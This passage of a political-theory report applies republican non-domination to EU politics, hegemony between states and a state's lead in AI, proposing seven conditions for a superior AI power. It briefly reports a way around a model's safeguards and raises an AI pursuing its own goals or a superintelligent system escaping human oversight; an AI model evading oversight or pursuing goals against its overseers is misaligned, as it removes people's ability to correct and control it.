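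Bellamy would leave fewer decisions to EU institutions. A European monetary fund, overseen by members of national parliaments, would keep banks supplied with credit. Governments that borrowed too much would restructure their debts, and decisions about tax and spending would return to national parliaments. This would remove much of the lenders' power, although poorer countries could still have trouble borrowing. Bellamy accepts that fairly generous temporary transfers may be justified if peoples need them to go on governing themselves.

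### Britain's exit

In June 2016, 52 per cent of British voters chose to leave the EU. A member can leave without anyone's permission, but once it gives notice it has two years to agree terms, and only a unanimous vote of the other members can extend that period. The remaining members decide by qualified majority what to offer, and if there is no agreement by the deadline, the country's membership ends. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a government may also withdraw its notice without the others' consent. Britain left in January 2020 and stayed in the single market until the end of that year.

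Leaving the European Union was expensive for Britain. The government's independent forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, expects the country's productivity to be 4 per cent lower in the long run than if it had stayed. In 2025, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that Brexit had already reduced national income by 6 to 8 per cent. Britain also agreed to pay more than £30 billion towards commitments it had made as a member.

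Bellamy argues that leaving the EU exposed Britain to control by other states and organisations. The record supports him only in part. In 2025 the United States set a basic tariff of 10 per cent on British goods and 15 per cent on EU goods, so belonging to the larger bloc did not bring better terms. But that May, Britain agreed in principle to follow the EU's food-safety rules as they change, in return for fewer border checks. British officials will be able to comment on draft rules but not vote on them.

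Most voters in Northern Ireland chose to stay in the EU. To avoid a hard border with Ireland, Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods, although its people elect nobody to the bodies that make them. Richard Price objected to this kind of rule without representation. The Northern Ireland Assembly can vote every few years to end the arrangement, and since 2023 a group of its members has been able to ask London to block some changes to the rules. These are real checks, but the assembly cannot propose a different rule, and the second check depends on London.

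Ireland gained from the negotiations over Britain's withdrawal. It has about five million people, and Britain, which once ruled it, has more than twelve times as many. The other members refused to conclude an agreement that would bring back a guarded border on the island, and Britain eventually accepted this. Ireland could not have obtained so much on its own. The union had pressed Ireland into a rescue programme in 2010, but it protected Ireland here, when the other members had no money at stake and nothing to gain by abandoning it.

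The right to leave protected Britain, which had its own currency and a large economy, better than it could have protected Greece in 2015. It also gives other members a reason to listen to a country that might leave, but a much weaker one if they expect its departure to hurt that country far more than it hurts them.

### Hungary's veto over Ukraine

Ukraine applied to join the EU days after Russia's invasion in February 2022. The EU divides membership talks into six clusters of subjects, and any member can block a cluster from opening. Hungary did so repeatedly under Viktor Orbán. His successor, Péter Magyar, who took office in 2026, also made Hungary's support conditional on Ukrainian laws protecting minority rights (Euronews, *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process*, 2026). Ukraine, which has a Hungarian-speaking minority in the west, changed its rules on minority languages.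 In October Hungary let two more clusters open but blocked the last two (Zoria, *Ukraine's last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut*, 2026). On 20 November diplomats expected Hungary to let those open too (Euronews, *Hungary to drop veto on opening full EU talks with Ukraine*, 2026).

Protecting a minority's schools is a reasonable aim, but Ukraine had no vote on Hungary's demands, and no court could judge them. A voluntary union must still be able to refuse a new member. The problem is that a single government can block an applicant at every stage, and add new demands after the applicant has rewritten its laws. Members could keep the veto for final admission but open negotiating clusters by qualified majority, as several governments have proposed.

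The veto also gave Hungary power over the other members, though they found ways to limit it. In December 2025 they extended the freeze on the Russian central bank's assets indefinitely, using an emergency clause that requires only a qualified majority. Until then, Hungary could have ended the freeze by vetoing a six-monthly renewal. Using the clause was a useful check on one government, but a majority that can choose which voting rule applies could use the same method against a small country with a better case.

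### What other groups of states could copy

Equal votes have worked best in the EU when members were writing general rules for a shared market, and worst when some members had money that others urgently needed. Strength has also mattered even when the rules were clear. In 2003, after France and Germany had broken the limit on budget deficits, the Commission recommended further steps against them. The finance ministers suspended the procedure instead, and neither country paid a fine.

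EU trade rules are harder for a strong government to escape because companies and citizens can rely on them in their own national courts. In 1979 a German importer used EU law to defeat a German rule that kept out a French blackcurrant liqueur. The German government would have had to disobey its own judges to ignore the outcome. Antigua won its case against the United States at the World Trade Organization, but it could not rely on the ruling in American courts and got almost nothing.

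Nicolaïdis warns against treating the EU as a model for the world. Its founders had just come through a war and wanted to restrain their own nationalism, and the United States protected them while they did so. She also thinks presenting Europe as the future of other continents repeats an imperial habit.

Other groups can copy the European Union's voting rules more easily than its courts. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) decides by consensus and has no court that can compel its members. In July 2012 its foreign ministers failed for the first time to issue their usual joint statement. Several members wanted it to mention their disputes with China in the South China Sea, and Cambodia, which had close ties to China, refused. Consensus protected Cambodia from its partners, but it also meant that an outside power could block a joint position by influencing only one member.

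The EU also has no member as dominant as the strongest state in some other regions. Germany produces about a quarter of the EU's output. If one member produced most of a group's output, the others could adopt the EU's double-majority rule and outvote it, but without common courts they would depend on that member's willingness to accept the result.

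## Whether a much stronger state can avoid dominating weaker ones

A state far stronger than the rest of its group might well agree to be outvoted. It might also be a decent democracy that has never bullied its neighbours and has promised in writing that it never will. Republican theorists disagree about whether this would make its neighbours free.

### A hegemon that never interferes

A hegemon is a state strong enough to set most of the terms on which others deal with it. Pettit thinks even a benevolent hegemon's neighbours would be unfree, because they would adjust their conduct to please it even if it never acted against them. For example, an island's ministers might give a port contract to a powerful neighbour's company just to be safe.

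Pettit counts non-domination among the goods that people have only if they would keep them in changed circumstances, including ones in which others turned hostile or indifferent. A neighbour that trusted the hegemon completely would be just as exposed to such a change, however good the hegemon's record, so the argument applies whether or not the neighbour's ministers are nervous.

Pettit leaves open the possibility that a much stronger state could avoid dominating weaker ones. He thinks social norms or the prospect of being shunned can sometimes be enough to keep rich citizens from using a power that the law has not removed. Similarly, a hegemon might not dominate its neighbours if it would lose something it badly wanted by bullying them, provided that loss did not depend on the hegemon's own goodwill.

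### Hierarchy by power of attorney

The political scientist Alexander Lanoszka is more hopeful, arguing in *Beyond Consent and Coercion* (2013) that some hierarchies between states do not involve domination. Scholars often classify unequal relations between states by whether the weaker side consented or was coerced, but Lanoszka uses the republican idea of domination instead. In hierarchies without domination, the stronger state holds something like a power of attorney. A woman who moves abroad can authorise a lawyer to sell her house. The lawyer then has real power over her property, but she has defined the task and can cancel the authority. Similarly, a weaker state may let a stronger one run its defence, and the relationship is free of domination if the weaker state can withdraw peacefully and by its own decision.

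Cuba shows why consent alone is a poor test of whether a stronger state dominates a weaker one. American troops had occupied the island since defeating Spain in 1898, and in 1901 the United States made their departure conditional on a clause in the Cuban constitution allowing it to intervene. A Cuban convention voted for the clause, and American troops returned in 1906. A 1934 treaty between the two countries cancelled the right to intervene, but under it the lease of the naval base at Guantánamo Bay ends only if both agree or the United States leaves. Cuba's government has wanted the base closed since soon after the revolution of 1959. Cuba signed all these terms but could not withdraw from any of them on its own.

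The Cook Islands, with about 15,000 people, come much closer to Lanoszka's standard. Since 1965 they have governed themselves in "free association" with New Zealand, which has responsibilities for their defence and foreign affairs. They can end the arrangement with two-thirds majorities in their parliament and in a referendum. But after their prime minister signed a partnership agreement with China in February 2025, New Zealand complained that he had not consulted it properly and held back NZ$18.2 million in aid. Leaving altogether would also put the islanders' New Zealand citizenship at risk. New Zealand is entitled to decide who its citizens are, so this consequence may be fair, but it still gives New Zealand considerable influence over the islanders, even though they are formally free to leave.

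New Zealand had been the weaker party forty years earlier. In 1985 its government, which had banned nuclear weapons from its ports, turned away an American destroyer because the United States would not say whether the ship carried any. The United States cut military cooperation and in 1986 suspended its promise to defend New Zealand, but it imposed no trade sanctions. New Zealand put the ban into law in 1987 and has kept it. By Lanoszka's criteria, this was a hierarchy that a small state could leave.

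Pettit could accept that and still point to a power that New Zealand had never delegated and so could not withdraw. The United States could have restricted imports of New Zealand's lamb and wool, and it chose not to. Lanoszka's test shows that an unequal arrangement need not involve domination, but it does not address the difference in strength between the states, which remains when the arrangement ends.

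### How the United States bound itself after 1945

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) compares the settlements that followed great wars and argues that a hegemon can restrain that underlying strength as well. Victory suddenly gives a state much more power. It can then dominate the other states, abandon them, or build institutions that they will accept. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so a victor that wants their cooperation must reassure them about both. It gives up some of its freedom to act, and in return they commit themselves to an order that suits it and may outlast its period of greatest strength.

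After 1815 Britain tried, to some extent, to limit its power through institutions, but Ikenberry thinks that undemocratic governments could not make believable commitments. Russia's foreign policy, for instance, depended too much on Tsar Alexander I. In 1919 a bargain was within reach, and Ikenberry blames its failure partly on President Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the IMF, the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO and a set of alliances in Asia. Its openness helped, because allied governments could see how Washington made policy and could argue their case there. Ikenberry calls these "voice opportunities". He also thinks the institutions limited the "returns to power", much as a constitution stops the winner of one election from making its victory permanent.

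His main evidence is what happened when the Cold War ended. The allies had lost their common enemy, and the United States was further ahead of its nearest rival than any leading state had been for three centuries. Yet NATO survived, and the allies did not combine against the United States.

The allies' lack of resistance is good evidence that the order was stable, but weaker evidence that they were free, since a kind master's slaves may not rebel either. Ikenberry himself mentions a rival explanation, that the United States had become too strong to be worth resisting. He also concedes that it tried to lock other states into the institutions while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible".

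The United States has also dropped rules when they became burdensome. Under the monetary system it had helped design in 1944, foreign governments could exchange dollars for gold at 35 dollars an ounce. In August 1971 President Richard Nixon ended this exchange without consulting them and put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports, which he lifted in December after they agreed to raise the value of their currencies. In 2003 the United States failed to win the Security Council's approval for invading Iraq and invaded anyway. France and Germany had every opportunity to voice their objections, but these did not prevent the invasion.

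The pattern is clearest in a smaller case, that of a protocol the United States proposed in 1963 to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes about the treatment of foreigners under arrest. The United States was the first state to use it, against Iran. In 2004 Mexico won a case under the protocol on behalf of about fifty Mexicans on death row, and the United States withdrew from it the following year. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that American courts did not have to apply the judgment unless Congress told them to, and Texas executed one of the prisoners that August.

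### Promises that the promiser can revoke

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound", because he can release himself. A state that makes a treaty is bound to others, and only they can release it from its duty, but the duty does not stop it from breaking the treaty. Pettit makes a related point about officials within a state. Citizens may impose conditions on how officials use their power, or officials may accept the same conditions because they think it right. The officials may behave identically in both cases, but the citizens control them only in the first.

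New Zealand's dispute with France over the *Rainbow Warrior* shows the difference between controlling an outcome and relying on a stronger state's promise. In July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. New Zealand caught two of them, and a court sentenced them to ten years in prison. France obstructed New Zealand's exports. Under a settlement arranged by the United Nations secretary-general in 1986, France apologised and paid compensation, and New Zealand handed over the agents, whom France promised to keep on a Pacific atoll for three years. France took both home early, in 1987 and 1988. An arbitration tribunal later found that France had broken the agreement, but it did not order their return. New Zealand had controlled whether the agents served their sentences while it held them, but after the transfer it depended on France to keep its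 promise.

A strong state can make a commitment harder to break by writing it into its own law. Its judges can then enforce the commitment against its government, but the weaker state does not appoint those judges, and the strong state's legislature can usually change the law. Foreign exporters gained when the US Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs, but they could do little when he replaced them.

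A hegemon's self-restraint, unlike a check imposed by others, can depend on who governs it. Suppose a strong state would gain 40 units by breaking a trade treaty with a weaker one. Its government values the damage to its own reputation at 25, and the weaker state and its friends could impose losses of 20. It keeps the treaty because the total loss of 45 would exceed the gain. A new government then takes power that cares only a fifth as much about its reputation. Its total loss would be 5 + 20 = 25, so it breaks the treaty. If the weaker state and its friends could have imposed losses of 45, the new government would have kept the treaty too.

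The two treaties look equally safe in the first year, but republicans consider the weaker state much freer under the second treaty from the start.

### Putting the check in other hands

The most direct check is joint control, under which the stronger state physically cannot act alone. Between 1959 and 1963 the United States based 60 Thor nuclear missiles in Britain. A British officer held the key that launched a missile and an American officer held the key that armed its warhead, so neither government could fire one without the other. When American cruise missiles arrived in 1983, Britain had no key. It could have had one by buying the missiles but decided against the expense, and relied on an understanding from the early 1950s that using American bases in an emergency would be a joint decision. Britain's legal position was arguably much the same in both periods, but only the key gave it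 a veto that worked without American cooperation. Joint control protects a weaker state only from the particular weapon, fund or decision it covers, as the key covered only those 60 missiles, and a hegemon will rarely share control of everything that makes it strong.

A weaker state can also hold something that the stronger one values, as Iceland did with the base at Keflavík. In September 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected, by 12 votes to 11, a treaty that would have let the United States keep its naval base at Subic Bay for another ten years. The Americans left in November 1992. A stronger state's assets abroad can also restrain it, but only if it cares enough about losing them. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it had roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves in countries that then froze them. Russia may not have expected the freeze, and a threat is a weak check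 if nobody has stated it clearly in advance.

A court ruling against a strong state needs some force behind it. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The WTO ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union had a list of American goods worth about $2.2 billion ready for retaliation, including products from states that would matter in the next presidential election. Bush lifted the tariffs within a month. The ruling established that the United States was in the wrong, which made retaliation lawful and easier to organise, but the pressure came from the European Union's threat. Antigua, which had an equally clear ruling against the United States but almost no means of retaliating, could not make it comply.

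The value of the right to leave an arrangement depends on how well a state could do outside it. Any member may leave the European Union, but this right helped Britain more than it could have helped Greece. After American forces left Subic Bay, China occupied Mischief Reef in 1995, in waters the Philippines claims, and in 1998 the Philippines signed a new agreement on visiting American forces. The Philippines had ended the earlier basing arrangement peacefully and by its own decision, as Lanoszka requires, but leaving also showed it how much it needed a protector. When a state lies between two stronger ones, leaving one can mean depending on the other, so its freedom improves most if both would accept it as a partner and neither can punish it for switching.

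A bloc can make such punishment harmful to the stronger state even when it cannot match that state's power, as in the example of states with 70, 12, 10 and 8 units. In January 2026 President Trump threatened extra tariffs on eight European countries for opposing an American takeover of Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. European governments discussed retaliating against €93 billion of American goods. Trump said he would not use force and, four days after making the tariff threat, withdrew it. The prospect of retaliation was probably only part of the reason, since American share prices had fallen sharply in the meantime and some members of his own party had objected. Denmark alone could have threatened much less retaliation.

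### How much freedom inequality allows

A weaker state can therefore be more or less free beside a much stronger one, depending on who can restrain the stronger one. If only the hegemon's own conscience, voters or judges can restrain it, the weaker state is dominated, however well it is treated. If the weaker state or its reliable allies can make interference fail or make it too damaging to attempt, the weaker state is free to that extent and in those matters. Britain in 1960 had a check on the Thor missiles but none on the rest of the American arsenal. Wood, who accepts only equal power or a global sovereign as protection against domination, would call all such positions unfree. His standard leaves no way to explain how New Zealand in 1985 was freer than Hungary in 1956.

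If non-domination comes in degrees, someone has to decide how much protection is enough. Pettit offers the straight-talk test but admits that no abstract measure exists. A government might speak frankly to a stronger state about fishing but cautiously about military bases, and republicans have no agreed way to decide from this whether its people are free.

The claim is weakest where it assumes that others will keep a check once they hold it. The United States ruled both Cuba and the Philippines after 1898 and kept naval bases in both. It left Subic Bay after the Philippine Senate voted against the base there. It is still at Guantánamo, although Cuba's government has objected for more than sixty years. The lease had expired in the Philippines and not in Cuba, but no Philippine force could have removed the Americans if they had chosen to stay. Staying would have meant facing a hostile population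 and the anger of other allies, which were real reasons to leave, but the Americans also chose to respect the vote. Even a good check therefore depends partly on the stronger state's willingness to respect it, and more so as the gap in power grows. If a state could seize a base, ignore a court and absorb any boycott with little harm to itself, its neighbours would hold their checks only with its permission, and Pettit's answer about the benevolent hegemon would fully apply to it.

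## What a superior AI power would have to do and refrain from doing

Advanced AI might one day give a single state so large a lead that its neighbours could check its power only with its permission. A superior AI power is a state whose AI, including that of companies under its jurisdiction, gives it capabilities others cannot match or counter. The United States leads at the end of 2026, with China some months behind. *Programmable Sovereignty* calls the position of all other states the "N‑2 problem". Of the N states, only two can try to build every part of an AI industry, and either can exploit the others' dependence with little or no warning.

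### How a lead in AI becomes power over other states

AI models can find flaws in software that human experts have missed. A state whose models found them faster than other countries could repair them could break into foreign ministries, banks and power grids. Such sabotage is older than today's AI. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant before researchers discovered it in 2010. On the republican account, a state that has secretly collected ways into a neighbour's electricity grid has power over that neighbour even if it never uses them. Defenders can use the same models to repair their systems, so losing access to the best models can make a country less secure as well as poorer.

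Intelligence agencies have long collected more messages than their staff could read, but an AI model can translate, sort and summarise them all. An agency with such a model could practise what Pettit calls invigilation on a whole government at once. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. They rigged many of the machines so they could read the buyers' messages. During the Falklands War in 1982, the United States gave Britain Argentine secrets obtained this way. An AI model running on a foreign company's servers could reveal far more, because ministers and officials might use it to draft the decisions themselves.

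*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) sorts what governments and companies gain from AI into the domains of violence, markets and rights. Military uses fall under violence. AI could direct more drones than human staff could manage, or use satellite and sonar data to find a rival's submarines. Countries with small nuclear forces rely on their enemies being unable to find all their missiles, so such detection would remove their main protection. Nobody has publicly shown that AI can do it.

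Persuasion is a less obvious route to domination. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with chatbots, and found that methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This matters to republicans because Pettit treats argument as harmless but deception as interference. A state that covertly misled another country's voters on a large scale could influence that country's government without pressuring its ministers.

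The most immediate route to domination is control over the chips, computing and models that other countries use. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". This gap limits what a supplier can demand. Suppose a country gains 100 billion dollars a year from the best foreign model and could gain 90 billion from a model it runs on its own computers. Losing the foreign model would cost it 10 billion a year, so it would give in to demands that cost less than that. If its own model were worth only 40 billion, it would give in to demands costing up to 60 billion.

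In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it could cut off other countries' access to advanced AI. The American company Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. On 12 June the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more limited public version, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and considered the flaw minor. To comply, it switched both models off for every customer.

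Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. On 30 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export Mythos or Fable, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. The partner governments had no formal say in either decision. They regained access but learned that the United States could remove it again in an afternoon.

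### Seven conditions

Pettit has not set out what a state with superior AI would owe to others. The seven conditions below are this report's own, derived from his theory and his critics' work.

A superior AI power would have to refrain from threatening, sabotaging or deceiving other peoples. Pettit's definition of interference covers all three, and AI makes them easier. The power could still bargain hard, and it could use a very persuasive AI to argue openly, as long as the AI's claims are true and people know which government is using it.

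A superior AI power would not monitor others' choices while holding the means to block them. It could still do some spying, such as counting missiles by satellite, which helps rivals trust an arms treaty. Spying endangers freedom when a state can read a ministry's draft decision in another country and stop it before the minister signs.

A superior AI power would have to supply models and chips under agreed rules, rather than as a favour it can withdraw. On Pettit's account, refusing to sell something is not usually interference, so a power that had never exported its AI would not dominate anyone by keeping it at home. But if a country has rebuilt its hospitals and tax offices around a foreign model and the supplier pulls out, it ends up worse off than if it had never signed, like a government whose IMF loan is cut off halfway. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance when the supplier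 may suspend service, how much notice it must give and who will hear an appeal.

A superior AI power would have to leave others free to build their own AI, to join together, and to stop using its systems. A supplier that blocked its customers' alternatives would increase its power over them. Unless a project would seriously endanger others, developing AI also passes Pettit's test for a sovereign liberty, because every people could do it at the same time.

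A superior AI power would accept the limits it imposes on others. No people can claim as a sovereign liberty what it forbids to everyone else. If a model is dangerous enough to need outside testing in Brazil, the same kind of model needs it in California.

A superior AI power would have to bind its own companies, because a treaty on AI gives other countries little protection if the companies that own the models are free to ignore it.

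Finally, it would give others checks that it cannot revoke. A kind master could meet all the other conditions for as long as he chose. These checks must still work after the leading power changes its mind. Examples are a copy of the model on the customer's own computers, a component that only the customer makes, or a shared key like the one British officers held for the Thor missiles.

Outsiders could look for the following signs that a state is meeting the conditions. Each condition also has a likely way of failing.

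| Condition | Sign | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| No threats, sabotage or deception | The state tells foreign owners about the software flaws it finds | It keeps the most useful flaws secret, and victims cannot trace the attacks |
| No monitoring with a veto | Customers can inspect the system and run it without sending data back | Inspections meant to stop smuggling also reveal what customers are doing |
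| Supply under agreed rules | An outside panel has ordered the supplier to restore service, and it did | The supplier alone decides what counts as a security emergency |
| Freedom to build, combine and leave | Countries that also buy from a rival keep the same terms | The best terms go to countries that give up their alternatives |
| Accepting the same limits | Foreign inspectors test the leader's own models | The leader exempts its military and its companies |
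| Binding its companies | Foreign users have won cases against them | The government relaxes the rules for fear of losing its lead |
| Checks it cannot revoke | A check has stopped the state from doing something it wanted to do | New models make the check obsolete |

Most of these signs become visible only in a dispute, so a long period of good relations would provide weak evidence either way.

### AI companies as dominators

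Few scholars have applied republican theory to both AI and relations between states. Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) comes closest, though it is mainly about the algorithms behind social media and advertising. Hamilton argues that the owners of these algorithms dominate political communities as well as individual users. Myanmar's military used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority, and the company had to decide whether to allow this. Before an important election in Turkey, Elon Musk complied with the government's demands to censor some content on his platform X. The Rohingya and Turkish voters had no control over these decisions.

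Hamilton's account depends on companies having a will. He discusses the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that algorithms could reduce domination because a program has no will and applies a rule without moods or favourites. They add that citizens must be able to challenge the results, since an algorithm can carry out the will of whoever built it. Their argument fits Pettit's view that only agents dominate, so an AI system that pursued its own goals would also raise the question of whether it was itself a dominator.

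Hamilton is less convincing on how much power the companies have. He acknowledges research that casts doubt on whether social media algorithms radicalise people, but replies that the potential to influence them is enough for domination. If an algorithm can barely change anyone's mind, though, that potential is small too. His examples of companies deciding what people may publish or use are stronger, because companies clearly can do this. In one, OpenAI cut off a man who had built a chatbot to stand for mayor.

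The fifteen countries that received Mythos were dependent on Anthropic even before the government stepped in. The company had chosen who would get the model, and no foreign government could have made it choose differently. The order of 12 June then placed the company under a stronger power that was no more accountable to foreigners. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) mentions reports that the United States may name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as national champions, which would make it even harder to separate company decisions from state ones.

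Hamilton concludes that people need institutions above the state, like those of the European Union, to hold such companies to account. He criticises Jamie Susskind's book *The Digital Republic* (2022) for relying on national regulation. A large market can do much by itself, as the EU's laws on digital platforms show, but a small country that threatened to exclude a leading AI company would probably hurt itself more than the company.

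### American policy at the end of 2026

In an executive order of January 2025, President Trump made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Dominance here means being ahead, and a state can be ahead without dominating anyone in the republican sense. Whether it dominates those behind it depends largely on how it treats them.

The American AI Exports Program promotes complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) gives its purposes as preserving American leadership and reducing dependence on technology from "our adversaries". The programme does not aim to reduce dependence on the United States. American content should normally make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value, and Americans must normally own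 at least 51 per cent of any company whose model is in the package. Officials can make exceptions for a foreign company selling in its own country, which leaves some room for local industry. But membership of the programme does not guarantee an export licence, so a buyer may choose a promoted package and still not receive the chips.

In November 2026 the government named the first 33 groups of companies, and its diplomats will offer their packages to foreign buyers from what it calls a menu. A buyer can leave a group that treats it badly for another, but it will still depend on the government, which controls the exports of all 33.

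The United States tightened its chip controls in the same week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It also restricts data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The bureau argues that Chinese companies can otherwise train advanced models by renting American chips abroad. This is a serious reason, and sovereignty does not entitle a country to help another evade a legitimate security rule.

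The form of the rule raises more difficulties for a republican. Companies with American parents do not need the new licences for the five countries if they report their activities, so a Malaysian company has to ask for permission where an American competitor in the same city does not. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting other American officials. The rule took effect when the government published it, and the public, including foreigners, could comment only afterwards. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. These would penalise governments for their choices, and the United States will decide which governments have tolerated evasion.

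The rule also formally repeals a late Biden administration regulation, never enforced, that sorted all countries into tiers and limited chip exports to most of them. That regulation was harsher on many countries, but its criteria were public, as Lovett asks of power. Trump has preferred separate deals. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes one that allows up to 300,000 advanced chips to go to Qatar by the end of 2028. Two-thirds are for data centres that American companies will run there, and American officials will monitor compliance continuously. Qatar may be content with these terms, but its supplier can inspect it, and it has no matching right to inspect anything in the United States.

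### China's open models and the summits

China's offer looks quite different, because its companies release many of their best models with open weights. Anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run it on their own computers. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Beijing is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A government that has downloaded a model does not have to send its data to China, and China can't take the model back. Open weights therefore meet the conditions about monitoring and supply better than the access that the fifteen countries had to Mythos.

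The protection covers only the version that people have downloaded. Chinese companies could stop releasing new versions, or their government could block the releases. A model is also of little use to a country that cannot get chips to run it. Chinese models tend to reflect their government's censorship, too. Users can sometimes remove it, as the American company Perplexity did in February 2025 when it released a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 model, but a small ministry may not notice the censorship.

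China's official proposals use language close to the conditions above. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 affirmed every country's equal right to develop AI and opposed using AI to interfere in others' internal affairs. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, with headquarters in Shanghai. These are commitments about how China will act, and it has not given other states a way to enforce them. In 2025 it also stopped production at some foreign car factories by withholding rare-earth magnets.

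The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and returned to the subject in 2026. When Xi Jinping visited Washington that September, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments still agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), commit them to "exchange views on risks and benefits". In Shenzhen on 19 November they agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), though the United States had tightened its chip rules just before the meeting.

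Other countries have reason to welcome these talks, because a limit that each power enforces on the other would be harder to drop than one that either had adopted alone. They also have reason to worry, because no third state takes part, and the only two states that can build every part of an AI industry could agree on rules that keep others from doing so.

### Middle powers' attempts at independence

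More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed it with public investment in their own computing, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but that together they can keep a meaningful choice of technology. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help organise such cooperation.

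The numerical example above suggests that these countries do not have to catch up with the leaders. A shared model that raised the value of their alternative from 40 billion dollars to 80 billion would cut the supplier's power from 60 billion to 20 billion, even if the model were always second best. In 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus, a modest model with open weights and training data, which showed that a small country can build its own. A fallback model would need constant updating, and it would lose value if the leaders pulled away quickly.

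Phillips-Robins and colleagues put more weight on chokepoints. They argue that a position in the supply chain that others cannot easily replace is useful in almost every future they consider. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Netherlands has kept these machines from China since 2019, after American pressure, so a country that holds a chokepoint may not be able to decide how to use it.

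The economist Cristina Caffarra objects to a related proposal, that Europe should offer its industrial data and expertise in exchange for access to American models. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she argues that tying European industry to American laboratories would lead to further capture. Her objection is right about assets that Europe would hand over, such as data, because Europe cannot threaten to withhold what an American company already has. The objection is weaker for assets that stay in European hands and need regular renewal, such as the maintenance of ASML's machines.

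### Whether a decisive lead would cancel every check

If one state's AI became good enough to replace foreign suppliers, defeat any cyber defence and win any war with little loss, that state could revoke whatever checks it had granted. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes a similar point about humans who try to oversee a superintelligent system. Republicans usually recommend reforming institutions, but if the gap in capability is the source of domination, a formal right to override the system achieves nothing for people who cannot use it, just as a treaty achieves nothing for a weak state that cannot enforce it.

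Some checks on a state would remain even if it had a large lead in AI. It could not delete a model from computers it did not control, and it would have to invade to stop another country from using its own chip factories. It would also have to be sure that coercion would succeed. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not force the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. It had few bombs at first, Soviet armies were strong, and Americans had little wish for another war. An AI lead might be more useful than the nuclear monopoly because a state could use it quietly and in small steps, but using it would still require factories, energy, soldiers and time.

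The objection does succeed against a state whose lead is so large that none of these obstacles matter, and the seven conditions would then depend on its goodwill. A republican therefore has to oppose any single state gaining such a lead, however well it intends to behave afterwards. The checks have to be in place while the leading state still needs Dutch machines, Taiwanese chips and foreign customers.

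American officials can answer that if they held back, China would take the lead, and that other countries would be worse off under Chinese power. They may be right about both. This is a good argument against one-sided restraint, but it does not make American power less dominating for the countries subject to it. Both governments therefore have a reason to turn their guardrails into limits that each can verify, and other states have a reason to ask to take part in verifying them.

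### Whether preventing a catastrophe justifies domination

A more troubling objection is that control over other countries' AI could be justified even though it would be domination. If a model could help a small group make a biological weapon or shut down hospitals in many countries, the leading state might save a great many lives by cutting off access or stopping others from building such models. People could die if it waited for every government to agree.

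Pettit's theory can accept much of this. No people has a sovereign liberty to endanger others recklessly, so stopping a reckless project need not take away any freedom its builders can claim. But whoever stops it must be subject to control. A state that alone decides what is dangerous has power over every project, including the harmless ones, and it benefits when its competitors must stop. The June order shows the problem. The government may have had good evidence of danger, but its letter gave no details. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of one narrow flaw, and foreign users had no one to ask.

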